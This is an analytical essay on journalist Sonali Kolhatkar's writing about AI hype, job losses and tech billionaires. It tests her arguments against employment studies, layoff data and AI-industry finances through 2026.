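# Sonali Kolhatkar on AI hype and corporate power in the tech industry

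## Kolhatkar's journalism and where AI comes into it

Sonali Kolhatkar is an American journalist and broadcaster on the political left. She hosts a weekly television and radio program, "Rising Up With Sonali", and writes opinion columns about work, race, immigration and the power of the wealthy. A few of her pieces are about artificial intelligence (AI) or the people who own large technology companies. In those, she treats AI mainly as an economic question of who owns it and who gains from it.

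Kolhatkar came to journalism from science. According to *Sonali Kolhatkar*, a staff profile in YES! Magazine, she earned two undergraduate degrees, in physics and astronomy, at the University of Texas at Austin and a master's in astronomy at the University of Hawai'i. In 2014 she gave a TEDx talk about the career change, "My Journey From Astrophysicist to Radio Host". She joined YES!, a progressive magazine, in the summer of 2021 and became a senior editor covering race and the economy. She has since left, and the staff list of *Economy for All*, a project of the nonprofit Independent Media Institute, now lists her as chief correspondent and writing fellow. The project produces many of her columns and offers them to other outlets. Her subscriber-funded program airs on Free Speech TV and the Pacifica network of community radio stations. According to Keen On America, a podcast that interviewed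 her in 2023, she has won Los Angeles Press Club awards for television anchoring and political commentary.

Her books reflect the same interests, and none of them is about AI. The first, *Bleeding Afghanistan* (2005), which she wrote with Jim Ingalls, came out of her work with the Afghan Women's Mission, a solidarity group she helped found in 2000 and still co-directs. *Rising Up* (2023) is about narrative and racial justice, *Talking About Abolition* (2025) is about a world without police, and *Breaking ICE* (2026) is about communities that resist raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations.

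Kolhatkar's columns include details about her working life that her official biographies omit. The news site AlterNet keeps an archive of her work from 2023, with *Billionaires envision a new utopian city to replace what they ruined* at the top. In a column there on the four-day workweek, she says she writes her weekly piece on her day off from another job, for pay and for pleasure, and calls it "a side hustle." In another, she recalls paying dues to SAG-AFTRA, the union of actors and broadcasters, while she worked at a nonprofit radio station whose managers kept trying to cut wages and benefits. She therefore brings a worker's experience to her writing about employers and their costs.

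### One column, many outlets

Most of what Kolhatkar writes for Economy for All is syndicated, which means other publishers reprint it. The project adds its credit line to each article, and outlets with similar politics run it on their own sites, sometimes shortened or under a new headline.

*Replacing the Capitalist Dream of AI-Driven Profits*, Kolhatkar's column on AI, blames employers rather than machines for lost jobs. At least five sites carried all or part of it, so anyone who searches for Kolhatkar on AI will find several copies of the same piece. Janata Weekly, an Indian socialist magazine, reprinted it in full, thanking Economy for All and adding that the editors do not necessarily share every view they republish. ZNetwork, an American left-wing site, also ran the whole text and credited the institute. Socialist Project, a Canadian group, kept the title but added its own subheadings,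 including "AI Storm or Clickbait?". A site called Globeistan printed the first part and sent readers to the institute for the rest. AlterNet also carried the column.

Changed headlines make the counting even harder. In the summer of 2023, AlterNet published her column "Solving homelessness is not that hard". *Sonali Kolhatkar*, the labor magazine In These Times' list of her work, includes what is evidently the same column under the headline "We Can Solve Homelessness (If We Want To)", with the same two-sentence summary.

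ZNetwork says it has more than 100,000 readers a month, but that figure covers the whole site. The outlets that reprinted the AI column are left-wing, and two are openly socialist. Syndication brings her argument to readers in India, Canada and the United States who probably already agreed with much of it.

### How much of her work concerns AI

AI comes up very little in Kolhatkar's journalism. AlterNet's archive of her work holds 31 items from early 2023 to about September of that year, and only one is about AI. Ten are about work, wages or unions: the contract fight at UPS, tipping, child labor, a strike in the Los Angeles schools, and the campaign against the union at Starbucks. The AI column belongs with these because it is about jobs, and Kolhatkar does not discuss how the software works, despite her scientific training.

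Her later work shows less evidence of AI coverage. ZNetwork's *Sonali Kolhatkar*, a feed of her articles, lists 30 pieces from 1 October 2024 to 30 December 2025. None has AI in its title, although AI was seldom out of the news in those fifteen months. Nine concern immigration or its enforcement, and others are about vaccines, gun violence, the postal service, and the January 2025 wildfires that forced her family out of their home for three nights. Titles alone don't give the exact share of her work that deals with AI, because a column on another subject may include a paragraph about it.

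Her coverage of the Hollywood strikes is more telling. Film and television writers walked out in May 2023 and actors in July, and both unions were bargaining over the studios' use of AI. Kolhatkar wrote one column when the writers voted to authorize a strike and another when the actors joined them, but neither mentions AI. She wrote about residuals (the payments writers and actors receive when a show airs again), mergers, and studio executives' pay. The omission is surprising because between those two columns she published the one about employers who replace workers with AI. Most likely, she took up AI as a subject for a week and didn't yet see it as part of every labor story.

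Five of her pieces bear directly on AI, on the owners of technology companies, or on billionaires' power more generally:

- June 2023: *Replacing the Capitalist Dream of AI-Driven Profits*, a column on AI and jobs.
- Late August or early September 2023: *Billionaires envision a new utopian city to replace what they ruined*, a column on Silicon Valley investors who bought farmland in California for a new city.
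- Between mid-2023 and mid-2024: *It's Time to Choose: Democracy, or Billionaires?*, a column on extreme wealth and political power.
- 29 October 2024: *Trump and Musk Are a Match Leading Us to Hell*, a column on Elon Musk's support for Donald Trump's election campaign.
- About July 2026: *How a powerful coalition is pushing back against data centers*, an episode of her program.

Only the Musk column has a firm date, the day ZNetwork posted it. The other dates are inferred. In AlterNet's archive, the AI column sits between an item on Trump's arraignment in Miami and a column on the loss of the Titan submersible, both events of June 2023. The column on the planned city cites newspaper reports from late August 2023. *It's Time to Choose* appears in the In These Times list between the homelessness column and one on Trump's criminal conviction in May 2024. That list also includes "Trump and Musk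 Want the U.S. to Become a Corporatocracy", but counting it as a sixth piece would be rash because it may be the ZNetwork column under another name.

A looser boundary could include two columns that are not about AI. In her column on the Titan, Kolhatkar attacks an entrepreneur whose company had dismissed outside safety checks as a brake on innovation, and she asks whether society will rethink "its faith in moneyed heroes". In another, from August 2023, she takes up Amazon warehouse workers' complaints about extreme heat. The columns show that she was suspicious of rich innovators, and of large companies as employers, before she applied that suspicion to AI or had any particular view of the technology.

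In the broadcast *How a powerful coalition is pushing back against data centers*, Kolhatkar interviews Thomas Meyer of the environmental group Food & Water Watch about data centers, the large buildings full of computer servers used to train and run AI systems. She describes the problem in her introduction and asks the questions. Most of the factual claims after that are Meyer's. She may well agree with him, but an interview is weaker evidence of her views than a column under her own name.

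### Asking whom a story serves

Kolhatkar's approach to AI comes from her work on narrative, the familiar stories people use to decide who deserves what and who is to blame. She asks whose interests a popular story serves and what it leaves out. In an excerpt from *Rising Up*, she argues that corporate news outlets report events as isolated incidents, and that audiences then fill the gaps with racist stories they already know.

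She has used the method on different kinds of news stories. In the hot summer of 2023, several news organizations reported how much productivity the American economy was losing to heat; the *New York Times* put the loss at more than 2.5 billion hours of labor. Kolhatkar asked why the coverage put the economic loss ahead of the danger to people working in the heat, and answered that "productivity" is an employer's measure. She took a similar approach to a CNN interview with Howard Schultz, then chief executive of Starbucks. Schultz took the interviewer to the public housing project where he grew up and said that hardship had given him his drive. Kolhatkar thought his story implied that Starbucks workers should be grateful for the chance to struggle, at a time when the company was fighting their union.

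This approach is good for finding motives and omissions, but it does little to establish whether a story is true. The hours lost to heat could be real no matter who counted them, and Schultz did grow up in public housing. Likewise, a forecast that AI will cause mass job losses might please a company's investors and also turn out to be right. Showing who benefits from the forecast gives readers a reason to check it but does not replace that check.

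### Three terms

Three terms from the wider debate help sort her claims about AI, though she uses none of them in the AI column.

*AI hype* is public talk that exaggerates what AI can do, or how certain its effects are, in ways that attract money, attention or compliance. A large claim that proves correct isn't hype, even if it raises a lot of money, and neither is an honest mistake that benefits nobody. Gloomy predictions can be hype just as cheerful ones can. For example, workers who believe that a machine will inevitably take their jobs may accept worse terms from an employer who had a choice in the matter.

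*Corporate concentration* is the gathering of wealth, infrastructure and decision-making power in a few companies and their owners. Kolhatkar was writing about it in other industries well before she wrote about AI. In her columns on Hollywood, she cites Amazon's $8.5 billion purchase of the MGM studio and the $43 billion merger of Warner Brothers and Discovery. She objects to the companies' size, but more to the major studios' ability to act together through a single bargaining alliance, which their workers can't do because they are split among many unions.

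*Democratic control* means that elected bodies, public agencies, workers or affected communities make the decisions about a technology, rather than its owners alone. One of Kolhatkar's columns, about Disney, shows why this is not simply government control. Since 1967 Florida had let the company govern the land around its Orlando resort and issue bonds to pay for municipal services. In 2023 the state's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, gained the power to appoint the board governing that land, after Disney had criticized a law that restricted teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity. Kolhatkar took neither side, writing that Disney should have no control over land, taxes or wages, and that lawmakers should not be able to trample on the rights of minorities. By that standard, moving a decision from a company to a governor is not enough, because it also matters what the governor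 does with it and whether the people affected have any say.

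## The argument that employers, not machines, replace workers

Kolhatkar's AI column came out about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Socialist Project's copy is dated June 2023, which matches the column's place in AlterNet's archive. The column opens with fears unrelated to jobs. AI could produce deceptive images that upend people's lives or propaganda that spreads mass fear, or it could become sophisticated enough to end the human species. Kolhatkar calls these "valid worries" but doesn't argue for them or return to them, so it's unclear how likely she thinks extinction is. Still, she doesn't dismiss talk of extinction as AI hype in this column.

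Kolhatkar sees AI as a tool, like a washing machine or a dishwasher. She welcomes tools that make work easier, provided that workers keep the same pay or get more. In her account, executives have the power to decide whether that happens, and they tell shareholders that they will raise dividends by replacing staff with software. She argues that headlines about whether AI will take your job leave those executives out, which makes a business decision look like something beyond anyone's control.

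### Who keeps the saved hour

Someone who buys a washing machine can decide how to use the time it saves, but when software saves a company's graphic designer three hours, the employer usually decides how to use them, because it owns the software and controls the working day. Kolhatkar allows for this with her condition that workers "reap the same or greater compensation".

Several economists made similar points that year. In February Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) warned that ChatGPT could mean fewer well-paid jobs for people with strong communication skills, but added that economic history "shows that it does not have to be this way." Baker (2023), in *AI, Job Loss, and Productivity Growth*, wrote that if AI did lead to mass unemployment, the cause would be "how we structured the rules". The Marxist economist Richard Wolff (2023), in *AI*, wrote that employers, not employees, decide when,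 where and how to install new technology. Kolhatkar makes the argument more personal, blaming "a small handful of humans" in boardrooms and asking why they are "so intent on replacing the jobs that the rest of us hold".

Kolhatkar's argument doesn't explain why illustrators' jobs came under threat when they did. By her own account, employers have been trying to minimize costs for centuries, but a publisher who wanted cheaper illustrations in 2015 kept the illustrators because no software could do their work. The software explains the timing, while the employers' motive helps explain who gets the savings. Kolhatkar is therefore too quick to set aside the debate about whether AI can match human creativity. An employer can try to replace people with a program that does the job badly, but probably can't keep that up for long.

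### Headlines about a coming storm

Kolhatkar has read many lists of the jobs most at risk from AI. Most include graphic designers, copywriters, customer service agents and telemarketers, several include journalists, and the most pessimistic add teachers and psychologists. She thinks publishers design the headlines for these lists as clickbait, to frighten readers into checking whether their own jobs appear.

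She offers no figures for this, but a later review partly supports her. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* examined 28 of the studies that news articles and opinion pieces cite most, and concluded that the direst predictions tend to get the attention. It also reports that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities in a March 2026 poll, up from 56% in April 2025. But 13 of the 28 studies found that AI was causing or would cause significant job displacement.

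Kolhatkar's example of an employer talking this way is Mathias Doepfner, chief executive of the German media group that owns Politico. He had warned that AI could make independent journalism better than ever "or simply replace it", and that only the publishers with the best original content would survive. She calls this "Darwinian logic". She has a point, since Doepfner would help decide how many journalists to keep, yet he talked about survival as if he had no part in it. But he was talking about the survival of publishers, and if he was right that a publisher could lose its readers to a better one, he was under pressure himself.

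A later case fits her complaint better. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of their roles unnecessary. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) quotes his prediction that within a year most companies would "reach the same conclusion". The prediction made his own company's decision sound like something bound to happen everywhere.

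### Two questions for ChatGPT

Near the end of the column, Kolhatkar questions ChatGPT, which she describes as "basically a smarter Google". She first asks whether a capitalist economic model centers human well-being, and it replies that capitalism "in its purest form" does not explicitly make well-being its primary objective. She then asks what system could replace capitalism and ensure the prosperity of the vast majority, and it offers five options, including socialism and a "resource-based" economy. She concludes, "Even AI knows that there are alternatives."

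Citing a chatbot's answers against capitalism is a decent joke but very weak evidence. A chatbot composes its answers from statistical patterns in a huge body of human writing, whereas a search engine at least sends the reader to a page whose author is accountable for it. Kolhatkar's second question also assumes that something could replace capitalism, so any cooperative answer will list replacements. Someone who asked which system had done most to reduce poverty would probably get a reply favorable to markets.

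ChatGPT's first answer wouldn't settle much even if an economist had given it. It went on to say roughly what defenders of capitalism have long said, that prosperity is a by-product of people pursuing their own interests. Kolhatkar replies that this is only a "belief" and cites Congressional Budget Office figures on inequality, which are much better evidence than the chatbot's answer.

In Anti-Capitalist Resistance's *ChatGPT is asked about anti‑capitalism*, an interviewer asked the chatbot for help in overthrowing capitalism, and it replied that it had no "personal opinions or agendas". Just Tech's *Challenging Tech's Imagined Future* reports that OpenAI's chief executive admitted the chatbot "may make up facts". Later chatbots are far more capable, but a reader would still have to check the argument in the answer, and after that it wouldn't matter that a chatbot had produced it.

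### Ten designers and a rival

An invented example shows how much choice an employer has. A studio employs ten designers at $60,000 each and has no other costs, so it spends $600,000 a year. The designers finish 1,000 jobs a year, which the studio sells for $700 each, leaving a profit of $100,000. The studio then gets free software that halves the hours each job takes.

| The owner's choice | Payroll | Jobs sold | Labor cost per job | Profit at $700 a job |
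|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss five designers | $300,000 | 1,000 | $300 | $400,000 |
| Halve everyone's hours at full pay | $600,000 | 1,000 | $600 | $100,000 |
| Keep everyone full-time and double output | $600,000 | 2,000 | $300 | $800,000 |

The software is identical in every row. If the owner dismisses five people, they lose a total of $300,000 in wages and the owner gains the same amount. If the owner halves the hours, ten people get back half their working week and the owner is no worse off. Doubling output is the most profitable choice, but only if the studio can find buyers for another 1,000 jobs, and it would probably have to cut its price to do that. Doubling output is still more profitable than dismissing people as long as each of the 2,000 jobs sells for more than $500.

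So far, Kolhatkar is right. The owner has a real choice, and nothing about the software requires a single dismissal.

Suppose a rival studio of the same size dismisses five of its ten designers and cuts its price to $450. Its annual profit rises to $150,000. The studio with the short week still spends $600 on labor for each job. If it matches the rival's price, it loses $150,000 a year, and if it keeps charging $700, its customers leave. By giving up all profit, it could charge $450 and pay ten designers $45,000 each for half the hours, but it can no longer afford to give them full pay, even if the owner wants to.

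Truthout's *BuzzFeed's AI-Produced Content Experiment Is a Glimpse Into a Bleak Future*, another critique from the left, blames competition between firms. If one company can use ChatGPT to produce three articles in the labor time its competitor needs for one, it has a clear advantage. Kolhatkar blames both a handful of executives and the system they work in, without explaining how the two fit together. She proposes to "replace" the man behind the curtain, but in Truthout's example a new owner would face the same competitor. She also calls an AI dystopia the "natural endpoint" of unregulated capitalism, though she has just objected to treating job losses as a natural phenomenon. Presumably she means that laws could prevent it.

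Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas built a formal model of a similar trap. Each firm chooses what share of its workers to replace with AI. The firm keeps the whole saving, but the workers it dismisses then spend less, and that loss falls equally on every firm in the industry. In their example, AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, so each replacement saves the firm 70% of it. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their lost income elsewhere. The industry therefore loses sales worth 35% of the wage for each worker replaced. In an industry of ten firms, the firm that dismissed the worker bears only a tenth of that loss, or 3.5% of the wage. With very many firms, each one automates at twice the rate that would maximize their combined profits, even though every owner foresees the result.

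This supports the part of Kolhatkar's argument that blames the system, and makes the character of the "small handful of humans" matter much less. But it complicates the case against corporate concentration, because a monopolist would bear the whole loss of sales and so wouldn't over-automate in this way. The result also depends on how much of the lost income people recover through new jobs or other support, a figure the model assumes.

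The owner would regain some choice if a contract also bound the rival. The Writers Guild of America represents about 11,500 film and television writers. Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* explains that the guild bargains with all the major studios. A studio that accepts limits on AI in those talks has less reason to fear that another major studio will undercut it.

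Kolhatkar continued to write about AI after her June column. Her two syndicated columns on the 2023 strikes leave it out, but she discusses it in a third, YES! Magazine's *From Picket Lines to Plot Lines*, which she wrote after visiting a picket line outside Disney's headquarters on 26 July. She calls AI an "existential matter" for writers and actors and one of the two issues at the heart of the dispute. She praises solidarity between unions but doesn't consider how a shared contract might change what each studio can afford to do.

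### New work, and who waits for it

Cheaper design benefits people outside the studio. A small shop that couldn't pay $700 might pay $450, and existing customers have $250 left to spend on something else, which creates work for the people who make it. Economists usually respond to fears about automation (the use of machines or software to do work that people did before) by arguing that it removes some jobs but also lowers prices and creates other jobs. Researchers at the Economic Policy Institute point out that productivity growth has not historically come with higher unemployment, and that gains elsewhere can make up for losses in particular jobs.

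The reply is that the people who lose the old jobs may not get the new ones, and they still have to pay rent in the meantime. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research finding that technology has pushed people out of work at a growing rate since about the 1980s, and that new kinds of jobs have sometimes appeared too slowly to make up for it. Kim Crawley, a freelance cybersecurity writer, told Alvarez and Steiner (2025) that she made a decent living in 2022 and 2023 but had lost sleep over the rent by 2025. When Alvarez asked whether AI was now doing her old jobs, she said no, the companies had just stopped offering her work. She blames AI, but her account can't rule out other causes. Another guest, Emmi, argued that earlier machines at least created maintenance jobs, whereas the goal of AI is to remove people entirely. Even if that is the goal, companies may not achieve it.

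In his 2026 essay *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously*, Hamilton Nolan suggests treating the question as disaster planning. He thinks AI can transform the economy even if its promoters are greedy and dishonest. He argues that union contracts could at least manage a reduction in jobs "in a way that doesn't utterly screw workers", but fewer than one in ten American workers has a union. Kolhatkar's argument about power doesn't depend on permanent mass unemployment. Even if new jobs eventually replace all the old ones, the executive who dismisses five designers doesn't bear their losses in the years before that happens.

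### Employment since the column

Kolhatkar cites no employment data in the column. Little was available in June 2023, though there is a good deal now. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI. They found no widespread job loss. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew about 6% in their sample overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

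Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists. This fits Kolhatkar's claim that the outcome depends on how people use the tool. The paper doesn't claim to show that AI is the cause. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and it shrinks when the analysis accounts for education.

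Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report with a similar finding. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic trends would predict, and says the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". It cautions that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. Kolhatkar wrote about executives who replace workers, but this kind of loss is harder to see and to fight because no one is dismissed when an employer never advertises a job.

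The strongest evidence of little effect comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, at 7,000 workplaces, in late 2024, and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. They compared workers who adopted chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after chatbots arrived. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but the firms that adopted chatbots weren't driving the decline. This weakens the case for blaming AI for the American pattern. But the records end in December 2024, and AI has improved so much since then that they aren't enough to determine what is happening now.

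An earlier version of the Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put the average time saving at 3%, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. In the later version, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work, so most of them kept their jobs and did more work in the same hours.

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries to compare foreign affiliates of companies that had adopted AI with similar affiliates of other companies. The junior share of the workforce fell at the adopters' affiliates, mainly because senior employment grew, and total employment may have risen modestly. This is closer to the studio that expands its output than to the one that dismisses half its staff, although most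 of the new jobs went to experienced workers.

American employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers attributed 20,992 of them to AI, according to the firm's figures in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from CFi.CN. From January to November they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 160% more than a year earlier and 21% of the total. Yet announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41% over the same period (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

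These figures record the reasons employers gave. An executive who wants to impress investors may cite AI rather than admit to weak sales, and one who fears a fight with staff may leave AI out. Kolhatkar's complaint about headlines also applies to the count, which lists AI as a reason for job cuts alongside economic conditions, although a company's managers made the decision in every case.

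## AI hype and the wealth of tech owners

A critic who dismisses an employer's claim that AI made job cuts necessary as "hype" could mean several things. Suppose a firm announces that its software now does the work of 200 accountants. The critic might object that the software may not be able to do the work, that the announcement may please investors whether or not it can, or that, if it can, the owners may keep most of the money that used to pay the accountants. People use "AI hype" for all three complaints, though strictly it refers only to exaggeration. Showing that the software is excellent would answer the charge of exaggeration without helping the accountants.

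In *Replacing the Capitalist Dream of AI-Driven Profits*, Kolhatkar says little about whether AI does less than advertised. She comes closest when she calls ChatGPT "basically a smarter Google", but she also treats extinction as a valid worry, which would be strange if she thought the technology barely worked. She says more about how talk about AI serves owners. She objects that job forecasts make an executive's decision look like a force of nature, which would be a problem even if the forecasts were accurate. She is most direct about who gains, writing that AI is booming because "it translates into a giant windfall for corporations."

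Kolhatkar's evidence includes a Congressional Budget Office report covering 1979 to 2019. She presents it as a finding about wealth, but the sentence she quotes is about income, and it attributes much of the rise in inequality to higher market income at the top. It doesn't support her claim that the rich "hoarded more wealth". The data also end three years before ChatGPT's release. They show who had been gaining in the American economy, which is a reason to expect AI to continue the pattern, but they don't measure AI's effect.

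### A private city and a presidential campaign

Kolhatkar makes her case against tech billionaires more fully in two other columns, neither of which is mainly about AI. One, from 2023, describes how Silicon Valley investors had been secretly buying farmland since 2017 to build a new city in Solano County, the poorest county in the San Francisco Bay Area. The closest it comes to AI is the self-driving cars in the plans. Her targets include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had argued in a 2020 essay that America's problem was a lack of desire to build things. She contrasts his idealism with a 2017 note in which another investor, Michael Moritz, told potential backers that the city "should be a spectacular investment."

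The Moritz note is good evidence that the investors expected to profit, because he wrote it for prospective investors, but that doesn't make the city a bad idea. Kolhatkar's wider charge is that billionaires caused the problems they now want to escape, including high rents, homelessness and traffic. She cites a regional report that the richest 0.001% of Silicon Valley households held more wealth than the nearly 500,000 households in the bottom half. That is about ten households, too few to bid up the rent on half a million homes. She doesn't consider whether the region built too few homes. If it did, the investors had a point about the need to build more.

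Kolhatkar's October 2024 column, *Trump and Musk Are a Match Leading Us to Hell*, is about political influence. Elon Musk's political committee was offering registered voters in swing states a chance at $1 million a day if they signed a petition. Kolhatkar calls this a scheme to bribe voters into backing Trump and treats it as a symbol of an economy in which officials and businesses do each other favors at the taxpayer's expense. She returned to that theme in the introduction to her 2026 broadcast on data centers, pointing out that Trump's AI plan incorporated recommendations from a lobby group for "the Big Tech companies profiting off AI". *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (Brookings, 2026) reports that tech leaders are putting tens of millions of dollars into super PACs, committees that can spend without limit on elections, to shape AI policy.

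Neither Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, nor xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appears in the titles or opening lines of the 40 Kolhatkar columns that ZNetwork and the Independent Media Institute list between October 2024 and November 2026. Other progressives have criticized both men for their AI businesses. Jim Hightower, a radio commentator, argues in *Big Tech Is Pushing for a New Feudalism* that AI is the key to a "feudal, fascist, technocratic" rule by Musk, Jeff Bezos and others. Kolhatkar has not made that claim in her columns so far.

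### What AI does in 2026

Over the past year, the claim that AI does less than advertised has become harder to defend. In October 2025, Naked Capitalism's *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* (2025) mocked Altman's statement that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people in every area. Fourteen months later, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, posted a five-page proof, found by AI, that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. A formal version passed computer proof checkers, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). The result rules out the view that these systems only produce plausible text, though it doesn't prove Altman right about AGI.

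Particular claims can still be exaggerated. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But they succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. An executive who fired a whole engineering team because of the mathematics would be making a mistake.

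This barely weakens Kolhatkar's argument, which never depended on AI's failures. If anything, better software makes her question about who keeps the savings more pressing.

### Two trillion dollars

Kolhatkar measures the windfall by a forecast that the AI market would grow twentyfold by 2030, from nearly $100 billion to nearly $2 trillion. She attributes it only to "one economic prediction". She takes this forecast at face value, although she is very suspicious of forecasts about jobs and market forecasts like this one help companies raise money. It may not be far off. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic took in $17 billion in three months, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic's annual sales would equal more than two-thirds of the whole market at the start of her forecast.

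Market size measures sales before costs, though, so a large market isn't necessarily a windfall. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites a Bain & Company estimate that the industry will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to make its new infrastructure profitable. This estimate and the market forecast may not cover the same products. But if they roughly do, the forecast that Kolhatkar reads as a bonanza describes an industry that barely earns back its investment.

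According to Reuters' *AI oligarchs race to transform the world before their money runs out* (2026), no earlier technology, including railways and the internet, attracted so much cash. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) gives Bloomberg's count of future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, though some of that is unrelated to AI and some is for leases that run as long as 30 years. The build-out has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their operations bring in. For now, much of the money goes to chipmakers, builders and power companies.

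Anthropic's accounts show the same thing on a smaller scale. The company reported a quarterly operating loss of $567 million on $17 billion in revenue, so it spent about $1.03 for every dollar it took in. It had made an operating profit the quarter before, and it blamed the change mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It has also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, equal to about 13 years of revenue at the current rate.

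The owners have still gotten rich. *Silicon Valley's young billionaires getting rich from AI* (2026) counts more than 80 AI billionaires on Forbes' annual list, with a combined $2.9 trillion, and 45 of them joined in the past year. Among them are Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run Anthropic. The company has an operating loss, but they could become billionaires because the value of its shares depends on what investors expect it to earn later. A founder who owns 2% of a company valued at $1 trillion has $20 billion on paper. If investors lose confidence and the valuation halves, the founder loses $10 billion on paper, even if the software is as good as before.

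The newest AI fortunes come from share prices, which respond to talk about AI. This ties talk to wealth much more tightly than anything in Kolhatkar's column, which mentions executives who promise shareholders bigger dividends. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, writes in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* that Altman "often tries to change the narrative with hype" when he is in trouble. His example is an OpenAI policy document from April 2026, published as people were questioning the company's finances. According to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), the document proposed a public wealth fund and taxes on the returns from AI. Marcus may be right about the timing, but a company that proposes taxing AI's returns presumably expects them to be large, and it could be correct about that whatever Altman's motive was.

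Some tech owners openly expect to gain the most from AI. Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies. Fore (2026) reports in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp predicts he will get 20x richer from AI* that Karp expects his $15 billion fortune to reach $300 billion while middle-class workers get modest raises. Karp also calls the flow of wealth to tech bosses the country's biggest problem. His forecast is a boast about his own company's shares, so it deserves as much suspicion as any other boast. But if everyone became better off and the gains went overwhelmingly to owners, as he predicts, Kolhatkar's complaint about distribution would still apply, though her picture of a dystopia would be wrong.

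### Rivals, and who owns the computers

The best evidence against corporate concentration is that the leading companies haven't been able to keep rivals out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models near the top in performance. Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best of these are only months behind. Customers can often switch to a cheaper model, which limits what any owner can charge.

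Competition also passes some of the gains from AI to users, and company accounts don't record those gains. More than a billion people use AI, many of them for free. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, Gommers and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. Kolhatkar doesn't count benefits like free access and earlier cancer detection, though her comparison of AI to a washing machine allows for them.

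Most AI challengers depend on the same few companies for money and computers. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* recalls that in 2023 a new crop of challengers seemed ready to upset the market. Two years later, the main players were Microsoft, Google, Meta and xAI, along with OpenAI, which Microsoft backs, and Anthropic, which Amazon and Google back. Most of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments is for computing and infrastructure, so much of what its customers pay will go to whoever owns the machines. Open-weight models don't remove this dependence, because although the download may be free, a business with thousands of users still needs somewhere to run the model.

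Competition between models can therefore coexist with concentrated ownership of the infrastructure they run on. If model prices keep falling, users gain and the laboratories' margins shrink, while the companies that rent out computers collect fees from all the competing laboratories. Those companies could also lose money if they build more capacity than anyone needs. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, argue that AI companies want to capture the value that entire industries create, and they call the resulting concentration of wealth and power society's greatest risk. The spending figures make this concentration plausible, but as of late 2026 the accounts didn't show whether it would be profitable.

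### When the machine works well enough

In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer argue from the left that critics of AI spend too much effort on exposing exaggeration. They define hype as a promise that a tool can do something it can't, and they think ending it would solve hardly any problems. One of their examples is the US State Department's use of AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech conflicts with its foreign policy. The software flags the wrong people, but if officials want to frighten foreigners into silence, the errors help, because nobody can be sure of being safe. Officials may therefore not mind if critics prove that the software is inaccurate.

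They make a similar argument about wages. Companies aim their advertising at investors and corporate customers, and workers hear it as a threat. The software can push down pay without matching a person's work if it is cheap enough that some customers accept worse quality, as they do with fast fashion and flat-pack furniture. A shop that used to pay a studio $700 for a good design may settle for a passable one at $150, and the designer then has to compete with that price.

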